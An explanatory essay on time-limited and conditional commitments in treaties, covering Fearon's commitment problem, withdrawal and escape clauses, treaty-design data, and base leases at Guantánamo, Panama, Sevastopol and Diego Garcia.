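# Time-limited and conditional commitments in arms-control treaties and AI agreements

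## What temporary and conditional commitments are, and why they are hard to believe

A temporary commitment is a promise that holds until a stated date. A conditional commitment holds only while certain circumstances last, or begins or ends when a specified event occurs. States make such promises when they lease out a naval base, cap the number of their missiles, sell a nuclear reactor or lift sanctions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made similar promises about what they will do if their systems become dangerous. One side gives something up temporarily or on certain terms, and must then rely on the other to return it or respect those terms. Between states, no court or police force stands ready to enforce the promise. The party that made it must therefore continue to find it worth keeping as circumstances change.

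Drafters use a few standard clauses to make commitments temporary or conditional. An end date, or sunset, is a date on which a right or restriction lapses unless the parties renew it. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, exporting countries accepted quotas for a few years, after which everyone had to negotiate again. A trigger is an event or finding that starts, changes or ends an obligation. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran received relief from sanctions once international inspectors reported that it had taken the agreed steps. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave an agreement, usually after a notice period, which runs from the party's announcement until its duties end. As the legal scholar Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties*, a state can withdraw from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of the victims of war, at a year's notice,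 but if it is in a conflict when it gives notice, it remains a party until peace comes.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend concessions it has made without violating or ending the agreement. For example, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a government could bring back protection for an industry that imports were hurting, and later return to its obligations.

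How any arrangement of this kind works depends on four things: the trigger; the certifier, meaning the party or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred; the default rule, meaning what happens if the parties do nothing or cannot agree; and how hard it is to reverse the arrangement once it is in place.

The answers are more informative than the name of the clause. A calendar date hardly needs a certifier, since nobody disputes what day it is, but a condition such as "once the danger has passed" gives great power to whoever decides whether it has been met. Default rules can also have opposite effects when the parties do nothing. The American lease of Guantánamo Bay from Cuba has no end date, so the Americans stay, while the quotas in a five-year agreement expire. Some commitments are also easier to reverse than others. Delegates can renegotiate a coffee quota, but a state that has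 taught another how to enrich uranium cannot take the knowledge back.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when others doubt a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it, even if the promiser is sincere when making it.

Much of the idea's present form comes from the study of war. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength and resolve. He also argues that governments may refuse a deal even when each knows exactly what the other wants and can do, because both can see that one of them will have an incentive to break it.

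Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can credibly promise to do so because there is no sheriff to enforce the agreement. Meeting every day for years doesn't help, because a threat to retaliate tomorrow deters an attack only if the victim would survive to carry it out.

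Fearon thinks that a rising power creates trouble more often than the advantage of shooting first does. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 a year. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and a larger p₂ from next year on; a war would cost B the amount c; and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to next year compared with this one. From next year A will be able to demand so much that B is only just willing to accept, and A cannot bind itself now to ask for less then. B must compare fighting at once with the best that A can offer, which is the entire prize for one year and poor terms ever after. Fearon shows that B attacks if

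δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 2, and let A's chance of winning rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Holding the prize for ever is worth 10. B's even chance of winning it now is worth 5, so fighting now is worth 3 after subtracting c. Waiting is worth 1 this year and 0.2 in each later year, or 2.8 in total after discounting. B therefore fights, even though A would have handed over everything this year to prevent it. If A's chance rises only to 55 per cent, waiting is worth 3.25 and B keeps the peace. In both cases, B fears the settlement it will have to accept once A is stronger, and does not expect A to attack later.

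The same difficulty arises when the thing under negotiation is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely, on Fearon's reading, because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a damaging war that neither side wanted. Fearon adds that the problem need not lead to war if the parties can divide the territory and trade it in small pieces, adjusting the balance as they go. It can lead to war when even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds in a war. He also notes that a rising state may do well to give away or limit some of its new strength. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

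Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worried that "commitment problem" might become a label for anything that goes wrong between sovereign states. He argued that the concept would explain nothing if the cases had only the lack of a higher authority in common. He showed that in all three of Fearon's situations (the advantage of striking first, the rising power and the strategic territory), a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power can break a bargain that would have left both sides better off. The mechanism is the same whether the shift comes from outside, for instance through faster economic growth, or from the concession itself. A promise to give back a temporary right over land, weapons or technology is therefore weakest where possession quickly makes the holder much stronger.

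Most agreements do not end in war, and a simpler calculation covers the ordinary case, in which a party that breaks its word loses the other side's cooperation afterwards. Say that breach brings a gain g at once and a loss L in every later year. With δ again as the weight on next year, the losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on without end, a sum that equals δL/(1 − δ). The party keeps its promise if

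g ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and a yearly loss of L = 5, the total loss from breaking the promise is worth 45, which outweighs a gain of 30. Now suppose the promise is to return something, such as a harbour on a long lease, and that during the lease the tenant has built docks and an airfield and come to depend on them. This raises the gain from keeping the harbour to 60, so the tenant now does better by breaking the promise, even though its patience and the value of the host's goodwill have not changed. For the tenant to keep the promise, the yearly loss would have to rise to about 6.7, or δ to about 0.92.

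This calculation assumes that the injured side can still punish a breach, which the gunslingers cannot do, and that the punishment lasts forever. If the cooperation was due to end in ten years anyway, the loss is worth only about 29, and even the gain of 30 becomes tempting. By this calculation, an end date appears to weaken a commitment.

A temporary arrangement can fail by ending too early or by never ending. It ends too early when a party that has granted a right or accepted a limit pulls out before the other has received what it bargained for. It never ends when the party that enjoys the right, or benefits from the limit, refuses to let it lapse. Safeguards against one failure tend to make the other more likely. A host that can cancel a lease at will runs little legal risk of a permanent tenant, but few tenants will build docks on those terms. A lease that can end only by joint consent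 protects the tenant's docks but gives the host no end date. The default rule therefore matters a great deal, because it determines which party has to persuade the other.

### What the law provides

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies rules for cases that a treaty does not cover itself. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, in the way the treaty lays down or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

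Article 56 was a compromise, and Helfer describes the dispute behind it. In a 1957 report to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the convention, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no exit terms should last until all the parties agreed to end it, with some exceptions. In a later report, Humphrey Waldock proposed sorting treaties by type. Under his proposal, states could leave alliances, military cooperation agreements and trade agreements, but disarmament treaties and grants of rights over territory would continue indefinitely. The Commission disagreed over his lists, and the final text refers only to the parties' intentions and the treaty's nature, both of which are open to argument.

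North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the covenant was not the kind of temporary treaty that implies a right to leave. The UN Secretary-General, relying on Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant in 2000, which suggests that it had accepted that it was still bound. Other governments have drawn objections by leaving treaties that have no exit clause, or by giving less than the year's notice required under Article 56.

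Article 60 also allows a party to a bilateral treaty to end or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Under Article 62, a party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. A party may not use this ground against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change.

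Arms-control treaties usually have their own exit clause, with wording that has become standard. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet anti-ballistic missile defences, for example, let either side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to give notice and describe the events. Most withdrawal clauses in other fields don't require reasons. But under this one, the party that wants to leave decides for itself whether the events are extraordinary and its interests in jeopardy, so having to explain can embarrass a government but can't stop it from leaving.

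The notice period constrains a withdrawing state more than the statement of reasons does. It is most often six or twelve months, and all the state's duties continue until it ends. The state also remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before then. It therefore cannot lawfully announce its exit and do what the treaty forbids on the same day. The convention does little to help a party reverse what it has already done under the treaty. Article 70 frees the parties from further performance but preserves the rights and legal situations that the treaty created while it was in force, so a party that wants its property back should have written that into the text.

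States do occasionally leave treaties. Helfer reports 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. These involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements, or 3.5 per cent.

### What states write into their agreements

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has compiled the fullest data on how often states use these clauses. She and her coders randomly selected 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, the published collection of registered agreements. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two-thirds are from 1970 to 1999. One group of coders recorded the problems the states faced and another recorded the clauses the states chose, so that a coder's view of the problem could not influence how they read the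 text.

Limited terms are normal in international agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that most of the 234 agreements in its sample have a finite duration, and that many of these are followed by another finite agreement when they expire. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the book that presents the sample, puts the share with limited terms at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. In an earlier random sample of 146 treaties, which Helfer summarises, two-thirds had limited terms, as did 44 per cent of the human rights treaties. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found escape clauses in 19 per cent of the 234 agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or limited term.

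The prominent arms-control treaties, whose exit clauses refer to "supreme interests", are a poor guide to security agreements as a whole. In a related study of 142 agreements, more than half of those on security had no exit clause, while almost all of those on human rights had one. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that most treaties in that sample are bilateral, which may have affected the result.

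Koremenos argues that states that want a lasting promise put an end date on it because they are uncertain about the future. Prices, technologies and governments change after the signing, which changes what each party gains. A state that fears such shocks may refuse an indefinite commitment, or accept one and break it when the shock arrives. It can, however, foresee that complying for a few years will benefit it. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), formally derived the prediction that states use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Data from random samples supported this prediction.

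The coffee agreements show how this mechanism works. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares of the export quota, which also fixed voting weights. African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the two camps could not have agreed on an indefinite treaty. A treaty with a limited term and a promised renegotiation gave each of them a reason to comply until the next round, and the members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. The United States, which disliked cartels but feared economic collapse among its Latin American neighbours, would probably not have joined an indefinite scheme either. The commitment was also demanding while it lasted, since importing countries had to enforce the quotas. Koremenos contrasts it with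 indefinite human rights treaties so vague that they require little of the states that ratify them.

The earlier calculation, in which a ten-year horizon made a breach tempting, assumed that cooperation stops at the end date. If the parties expect to renew, most of the future loss from a breach still deters them, and the short term reduces the chance that a shock will push g above that loss before they can renegotiate. The statistical tests support the claim that states choose finite terms when the future is uncertain. They are less direct evidence on whether states then keep their commitments more faithfully, and for that the argument relies on cases like coffee.

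The kind of change the parties face also matters. Koremenos considers shocks that nobody can predict and that might favour either side, while Fearon considers changes that everybody can predict and that favour one side. A bigger coffee quota did not give Brazil the means to refuse the next negotiation, but a base, a stockpile or a technical lead may give its holder those means. The holder would then be best placed to ignore the end date just when it arrives.

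Finite terms also let negotiators reach agreement sooner, though the agreement is less durable. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without a finite duration provision took twice as long to negotiate. The longer an agreement will bind the parties, the more they gain by holding out for better terms.

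Escape clauses handle uncertainty differently, by letting a party suspend its obligations for a while as the agreement continues. Rosendorff and Milner asked when this strengthens cooperation and when it weakens it. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause and then set their trade barriers year after year. Domestic pressure for protection changes each year, because industries in trouble lobby harder, and neither government can predict the next year's pressure. If there is no penalty, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement restrains nobody. If the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. The clause works with a penalty between these extremes, which a government will accept in a bad year but not in a normal one. By accepting it, the government also signals that it intends to return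 to compliance.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of that price. Suppose that breach usually brings a gain of 30 but in an occasional bad year brings 60, against a loss of 45 from the collapse of cooperation. Without an escape clause the party holds firm in normal years and breaks the agreement for good in the first bad one. A fee of 20 would be too low, since the party would pay it every year to collect 30. A fee of 50 would be too high, since outright breach costs only 45. Anything between 30 and 45 keeps the party compliant in normal years and inside the agreement in bad ones. (A full model would also have to count how the clause changes the value of future cooperation.)

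GATT practice followed this pattern, at least on paper. A country that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation. But governments could also bring antidumping cases, which are complaints that foreign firms are selling below a fair price. These cases allowed protection without compensation, and other economists have called them a poor man's escape clause. The burden of leaving a commitment therefore depends on the least demanding exit available.

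Rosendorff and Milner supposed that sunset clauses and planned renegotiations are more burdensome than escape clauses and that states therefore use them less. But in Koremenos's sample, most agreements have finite terms and fewer than one in five has an escape clause. Trade, Rosendorff and Milner's subject, is an exception to this pattern. They note that the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation agreements had no escape clause. A plausible reason is that a government can remove a tariff after a season of damage, whereas a rival that suspends a missile limit for two years returns to the agreement with more missiles.

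Koremenos, like Rosendorff and Milner, explains a treaty's clauses by the problem the parties face at the time. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) object in *Design in Context* that this leaves out the partners' existing agreements with each other, which they find also shape design. If states choose clauses to make their promises credible, clauses that have worked before should influence the next agreement. One of Koremenos's own examples fits this point. The United States and Taiwan concluded four limited-term food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, and the conditions became steadily more precise, with supply periods, maximum quantities and rules on shipping payments. Uncertainty in commodity markets explains why each agreement was short, but it less easily explains why the fourth was so much more exact than the first. That change looks more like the result of the partners' earlier dealings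 with each other. States that have no such history, or that are writing rules for a technology no treaty has covered, have to choose their clauses without that experience.

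## Guantánamo Bay, the Panama Canal and Sevastopol: rights over territory

Governments have rented harbours, airfields and strips of land to one another for well over a century, and three of these temporary grants turned out very differently. The United States still occupies Guantánamo Bay under a 1903 lease, although Cuba has demanded the land back since its 1959 revolution. The United States handed the Panama Canal to Panama on 31 December 1999, as it had promised in 1977. Russia was renting its naval base at Sevastopol from Ukraine, with 28 years left on the lease, when it annexed the city and the rest of Crimea in 2014.

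### Incomplete contracts over territory

No lease can provide for everything that may happen over several decades. The parties cannot foresee everything, and their descriptions of what they do foresee are sometimes too imprecise for an outsider to judge. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. The economist Oliver Hart recalls that he and his colleague Sanford Grossman came to see that a critical question about these contracts is who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. They called this right the residual control right and concluded that owning an asset means holding it.

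*Contracting States*, by the political scientists Cooley and Spruyt, applies this idea to sovereignty, which it treats as a bundle of rights that states can divide and trade. Spruyt (2009) summarises the theory in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*. A use right entitles its holder to the benefits of an asset, such as docking warships in a harbour. A control right is formal ownership, including the power to sell or transfer the asset. Residual rights of control cover any use that the original contract did not specify. For example, a state might let another extract oil from part of its territory and also grant it the residual rights. If the land later proves useful as an airfield, the state extracting the oil gets that benefit too.

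Spruyt expects whoever holds the residual rights to have the stronger bargaining position when the parties renegotiate, even against a much more powerful partner. In his examples of military bases, the host holds these rights, as in the United States' negotiations with considerably weaker countries where it keeps bases. A host gains further leverage if another state also seeks an agreement with it. Before Uzbekistan expelled American forces from their base in July 2005, Russia had signalled that it would offer a partnership that intruded less on Uzbek domestic affairs. Spruyt also expects each renegotiation to make a vague agreement more exact. Because others can see that the holder of the residual rights may exploit them later, the holder bears most of the burden of making its promises believable.

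Investing in the site makes the tenant more vulnerable. The economist Oliver Williamson, on whose work the theory builds, called an asset specific if it is worth much less outside the relationship for which its owner built it. A dry dock is specific because a departing navy cannot take it along. Suppose a tenant has spent 60 on docks and would have to spend another 60 to move to a different harbour. When the lease comes up for renewal, the host can raise the rent by up to 60 before the tenant would do better to move, a problem economists call hold-up.

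The host can do this only if it can make the tenant leave. If the tenant could stay without permission at a cost of 20, counting soldiers, lost trade and damaged alliances, the host cannot extract more than 20. Let m be the tenant's cost of moving or doing without the site, and s its cost of staying against the host's will. The most that the host can extract, R, is then limited by the smaller of the two:

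R ≤ min(m, s).

This formula is a simplification and goes beyond Spruyt's propositions, but it shows when they should hold. A weak host can bargain hard with a strong tenant as long as s is high. When s is low, possession is worth more than legal title, and the docks that exposed the tenant to hold-up become a reason to stay.

### Guantánamo Bay: a lease that only the tenant can end

The United States occupied Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898, and Congress set terms for ending the occupation. Under the Platt Amendment of 1901, Cuba had to accept an American right to intervene in its affairs and had to sell or lease land for naval stations and for coaling stations, where steamships refuelled. Cuba wrote these terms into its constitution, and the occupation ended in May 1902. In February 1903 the two countries' presidents signed a lease of land at Guantánamo and at Bahía Honda, on the north-west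 coast.

Under the lease, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States recognised Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land, and Cuba agreed that the United States would exercise "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as it occupied the land. The United States could use it only for coaling or naval stations. The supplementary lease of July 1903, reproduced by the University of Oslo, set the rent at $2,000 a year. *Resolution of Issues Regarding Cuba-U.S. Lease of Guantanamo Bay* (2015), a post on the legal blog dwkcommentaries, notes that the February agreement, unlike most leases, fixed no period. The grant was to last for as long as the stations were needed, and in practice the United States decided whether they were. It soon lost interest in Bahía Honda and had abandoned it by 1916, according to Strauss, who has written a history of the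 lease.

In 1934 Franklin Roosevelt's administration gave up the right to intervene in Cuba when the two governments replaced the treaty that contained it. Article III of the new treaty continued the lease of Guantánamo Bay until both governments agreed to modify or end it. *Guantánamo Bay’s Quasi-Colonial Status*, an article in a New York University law journal, describes the lease as perpetual unless both nations agree to cancel it or the United States abandons the station.

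Either party can block a change under this default rule, but that power helps only the party that prefers things as they are. The United States can end the lease on its own by leaving, or prolong it by declining to negotiate, and Cuba can do neither. The arrangement needs no certifier, because anyone can see whether the Americans have left, and the United States itself decides whether to consent to leave. Reversing the lease would be fairly simple in practice, as the base covers only 45 square miles and Cuba governs everything around it.

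Cuba's revolutionary government has objected to the lease on several grounds. The Cuban state news agency Prensa Latina (2025) cites Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force. The Platt Amendment, which Cuba accepted while American troops occupied the island, fits this description well. But dwkcommentaries' *Does Cuba Have a Right To Terminate the U.S. Lease of Guantanamo* points out that the convention does not apply to treaties that states made before they joined it, and Cuba joined only in 1998. The United States has never ratified it. The rule against coercion also rests on the principles of the United Nations Charter of 1945, whereas in 1903 international law generally upheld treaties that a stronger state had forced on a weaker one.

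In 1970 Cuba argued that the lease had lost its purpose. The United States had taken the land to protect Cuban independence, and the 1934 treaty rested on friendly relations that no longer existed. The Cuban foreign minister has since complained that the agreement has no termination clause (Morning Star, *Cuba calls for an end to treaty that created the US base*).

Another objection concerns how the United States uses the land. It has held Haitian and Cuban migrants at Guantánamo since the 1990s and terrorism suspects since January 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered an expansion of the migrant facilities. Cuba's Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned the order in *Cuba rejects U.S. decision to incarcerate migrants in the Guantanamo Naval Base*. A prison is hard to describe as a coaling or naval station, so Cuba could allege a material breach and end the lease. This seems the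 most promising of Cuba's arguments because it needs no retroactive rule. However, Cuba has no court in which to bring it, since an international court could hear the case only if the United States consented.

In November 1960, as relations were breaking down, President Eisenhower answered that the American rights rested on agreements with Cuba, that only the two governments together could change those agreements, and that the United States did not intend to do so. On this view, the 1934 treaty also cured any defect in the 1903 lease, because Cuba confirmed the lease in the same treaty that ended the American right to intervene. A Cuban lawyer might reply that the provisional president whose government made the treaty had taken office with American approval four months earlier. Neither side has had to prove its case in court, and the base has remained American under the default rule.

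Guantánamo is consistent with Spruyt's theory, even though Cuba is the sovereign and has wanted to renegotiate for over sixty years without obtaining anything. The rent is now $4,085 a year, paid in cheques that Cuba declines to cash. The theory concerns whoever decides what the contract left out, and at Guantánamo that party is the United States. Nobody in 1903 provided for a detention camp, and when the question arose, the United States settled it alone. The US Supreme Court came close to saying so in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The government had argued that foreign prisoners there could not challenge their detention because the base lay outside American sovereignty. The court rejected this argument, holding that the United States had de facto sovereignty over the base.

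Cuba tried another form of hold-up in February 1964, when Fidel Castro cut off the base's water supply. The Navy brought water in by ship and then built a desalination plant, which removed Cuba's main source of practical leverage. Since then the United States has lost little by staying without Cuban goodwill, so by the formula above Cuba can extract very little.

### The Panama Canal: a tenant that left on the date

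On paper, the United States had an even stronger position in Panama. Two weeks after Panama broke away from Colombia in November 1903 with American help, Panama's envoy, the Frenchman Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed a treaty that granted the United States a zone ten miles wide in perpetuity. Within it, the United States held all the rights it would have if it were sovereign, and Panama could exercise none of them. The Americans opened the canal in 1914 and ran the Canal Zone as an American territory, with its own police, courts and schools. The canal was also a highly specific asset, since it could not be moved or easily put to another use.

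Holding the Canal Zone became harder for the United States over time. In January 1964 a dispute about flying the Panamanian flag in the Zone set off riots in which about twenty Panamanians and four American soldiers died, and Panama broke off diplomatic relations for three months. When the UN Security Council met in Panama City in 1973, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a new canal treaty. President Carter said on television in February 1978 that defending the canal in a hostile environment might take at least 100,000 armed men. A single saboteur could close it by damaging a lock or a dam. The perpetual grant was still in force, but it could not prevent unrest or sabotage by people who lived beside the canal.

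Carter and Panama's ruler, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties in September 1977. The first, the Panama Canal Treaty, was to end at noon on 31 December 1999, when Panama would take over the canal in working order and free of debt. The handover did not require a finding that Panama was stable or competent, or that the region was secure. The American rights would expire even if both governments did nothing.

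The treaty also spread the transfer over two decades. The Canal Zone ceased to exist on 1 October 1979, when the treaties came into force, and Panama began to take over land, ports and a railway. A new US government agency, with five American and four Panamanian directors, ran the canal itself. The agency had an American administrator and a Panamanian deputy until the end of 1989, and a Panamanian administrator and an American deputy from 1990. Panamanians gradually took over more of the skilled work, including piloting ships, and by 1999 they made up the great majority of the workforce. To keep the canal, the United States would therefore have had to run it mostly with workers from the country whose rights it had just violated.

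The second treaty, on neutrality, has no end date. Both countries agreed to keep the canal open to ships of all nations on equal terms, in peace and war. After 1999 only Panama may operate the canal or keep troops and military installations on its territory. The United States gave up possession but kept a permanent right to use the canal, and its warships, like Panama's, have the right to pass through quickly.

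Many senators thought this too weak, and approval needed two-thirds of the Senate. Dennis DeConcini, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a condition that lets each country independently take the steps it "deems necessary" to reopen the canal, including military force in Panama, if the canal closes or something interferes with its operation. The country that wants to act decides whether the trigger, an interference, has occurred. The Senate adopted the condition and then approved the neutrality treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

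Torrijos had already won a referendum on the treaties, but the condition nearly led him to reject them because it resembled the right of intervention that Panama had spent decades trying to remove. The Senate's leaders resolved the problem in April 1978 by adding a reservation to the canal treaty. It allows American action only to keep the canal open, neutral, secure and accessible, and gives the United States no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The reservation limits the purpose of an intervention, but the United States can still judge for itself whether the canal is in danger.

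In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama to remove its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, and President George H. W. Bush named the protection of the canal treaties among his reasons. American forces controlled the whole country for a time, but the United States did not use that control to revise the end date for its rights over the canal. A Panamanian became the canal's administrator in 1990, on schedule. Later in the decade the United States wanted to keep some troops in Panama at a proposed international centre against drug trafficking, but the talks failed in 1998 and the last American forces left the following year.

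Several things explain why the United States kept its word, and their effects are hard to separate because they all favored leaving. The canal had lost military value because the Navy's largest aircraft carriers could not fit through the locks. The neutrality treaty secured the passage that American trade needed, so the loss from giving up possession (m in the formula) was small. Staying would have united Panama and much of Latin America against the United States, so s was large. The DeConcini condition made leaving not quite irrevocable. The stages kept each step small, which fits Fearon's point about dividing up strategic territory. The least convincing explanation is that the treaty's legal form alone bound the United States, since a perpetual treaty had bound Panama just as firmly in 1903 and did not survive Panamanian resistance.

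Spruyt's theory fits the outcome, in which Panama out-negotiated a superpower, but it explains the cause less well. The United States held nearly all the residual rights under the 1903 treaty, which according to the theory should have given it the leverage. Panama gained its influence from unrest and diplomacy outside the contract.

In December 2024, shortly before returning to office, President Trump threatened to demand the canal back if Panama did not respect the moral and legal terms of its transfer. In his inaugural address on 20 January 2025 he claimed that China was operating the canal and that the United States was "taking it back". Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, replied that the canal was and would remain Panamanian. A Panamanian state agency operates the canal, but a subsidiary of CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong company, had run ports at both ends since 1997, and this was the factual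 basis for the American complaint. The neutrality treaty has no clause returning the canal to the United States, even if Panama breaks the treaty. The DeConcini condition does let the United States decide for itself whether something is interfering with the canal, but counting Chinese ownership of two ports as interference would be a very loose reading, as ships have continued to pass.

Panama nevertheless made concessions under the pressure. In February 2025 it announced that it would leave China's Belt and Road investment programme. In April it agreed that American troops could train at Panamanian-run facilities, some of them former American bases, for a renewable three-year period. Mulino ruled out permanent bases, but critics in Panama argued that even rotating forces breach the rule that only Panama may keep troops in the country. In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court held CK Hutchison's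 port concession unconstitutional. The 1999 end date has held for ownership of the canal, but a later American government could still use the permanent treaty, which lets the United States judge for itself when it may act.

### Sevastopol: a tenant that took the property

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its Black Sea Fleet was based at Sevastopol, in newly independent Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine argued over the ships and the port for more than five years. In agreements of May 1997 they divided the fleet, with Russia getting about four-fifths of the ships, and Ukraine leased Russia the main bases for 20 years. The rent was about $98 million a year, which Russia paid by writing off Ukrainian debt. After 2017 the lease would renew automatically for five years at a time unless either side gave a year's written notice. Automatic renewal slightly favoured Russia, but Ukraine could end the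 lease without Russia's consent, whereas Cuba needs US consent to end the Guantánamo lease. A friendship treaty signed the same week as the 1997 agreements confirmed Ukraine's borders, including Crimea.

The 1997 agreements limited what Russia could keep in Crimea to 25,000 personnel, 132 armoured vehicles, 24 large artillery pieces and 22 land-based combat aircraft, with no nuclear weapons. Russian forces had to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and laws and coordinate movements outside their bases with the Ukrainian authorities. Russia had to report its numbers to Ukraine once a year, and joint commissions of the two governments dealt with disputes. There was no outside inspector or arbitrator, so Ukraine depended largely on Russia's own reports and on what Ukrainian officials could see from outside the bases.

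These controls proved weak in August 2008, when ships from Sevastopol took part in Russia's war with Georgia. The lease had not settled whether Russia could wage war on a third country from the base. Ukraine held legal title and claimed the right to decide. President Viktor Yushchenko, who wanted the fleet gone by 2017, decreed that Russia must give 72 hours' notice of ship movements. Russia, which controlled the ships, replied that its fleet did not answer to Ukraine's president and ignored the decree.

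Yushchenko's successor, Viktor Yanukovych, met President Dmitry Medvedev at Kharkiv in April 2010 and agreed to extend the lease by 25 years, to 2042. In return Russia took up to $100 off the price of each thousand cubic metres of gas that it sold to Ukraine. The two governments valued the discount at about $40 billion over ten years, or roughly $4 billion a year, some forty times the old rent. Spruyt's theory would predict that Ukraine could charge heavily for giving up its right to refuse renewal, because Russia had no equally good port. Novorossiysk was smaller and more exposed to winter storms, and Russia had spent two centuries building dockyards and a naval tradition at Sevastopol.

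But Russia paid Ukraine in a form it could withdraw. The discount reduced a price that Russia's state company set, and Ukraine had no other large supplier. Ukraine had traded a right it could have used in 2017 for benefits it had to collect from its tenant year by year.

In February 2014, mass protests drove Yanukovych from power. Within days, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia staged a referendum under occupation on 16 March and annexed the peninsula two days later. At the end of March, Russia's parliament cancelled the fleet agreements, reasoning that Russia did not need to rent a port in its own territory. Gazprom, the state gas company, withdrew the discount, and Medvedev, by then prime minister, suggested that Ukraine should repay $11 billion of past benefits. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100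 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

The fleet's presence made the seizure of Crimea much easier. Russia already had thousands of marines and sailors there, along with secure harbours and airfields for bringing in more, and its troop movements at first looked like routine base activity. President Putin claimed in his annexation speech that Russia had never exceeded the limit of 25,000 personnel. Whatever the true number, the limit was the wrong safeguard because it allowed a force large enough to take the peninsula. Russia could have stayed within it while breaking the rules on sovereignty and movement, which nobody could enforce.

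Putin also explained that he had not wanted to see NATO's navy in Sevastopol. This suggests that the commitment problem worked in both directions. Ukraine could not be sure that Russia would remain a tenant, and Russia did not trust a new government in Kyiv to honour a lease that the old one had signed over fierce opposition in parliament. The lease had 28 years left, but Russia expected its position to worsen and found Ukraine unusually weak, so for a short time it seemed to have little to lose by staying by force. Fearon's model of a state that acts now because it expects worse terms later fits these events better than a theory about who holds residual rights, under which Ukraine still held them.

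Russia underestimated the long-term harm it would suffer from the annexation, which brought sanctions and helped to turn most of Ukraine towards the West. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukrainian missiles and naval drones made Sevastopol so dangerous that Russia moved many of its ships to Novorossiysk, the port it had tried so hard to avoid depending on. Even so, Ukraine has not regained the territory.

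### Diego Garcia: a 99-year term that has not begun

Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, has a base that Britain and the United States operate jointly. Britain detached the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and removed the inhabitants, the Chagossians, to make way for the base. In an exchange of notes in 1966, it made the islands available to the United States for 50 years, with a 20-year extension unless either side gave notice. Neither did, so the extension began in 2016. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands.

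Under a treaty that Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025, Mauritius is sovereign over the whole Chagos Archipelago and authorises Britain to exercise its rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years (text accompanying Bagheri, 2025, *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Mauritius concerning the Chagos Archipelago*). The two countries may extend the term by 40 years if they agree on conditions at least two years before it ends. If they fail to agree, the treaty terminates, which is the reverse of the default at Guantánamo. Britain would still have a right of first refusal for 40 years, so Mauritius would have to offer Britain any terms it offered another tenant.

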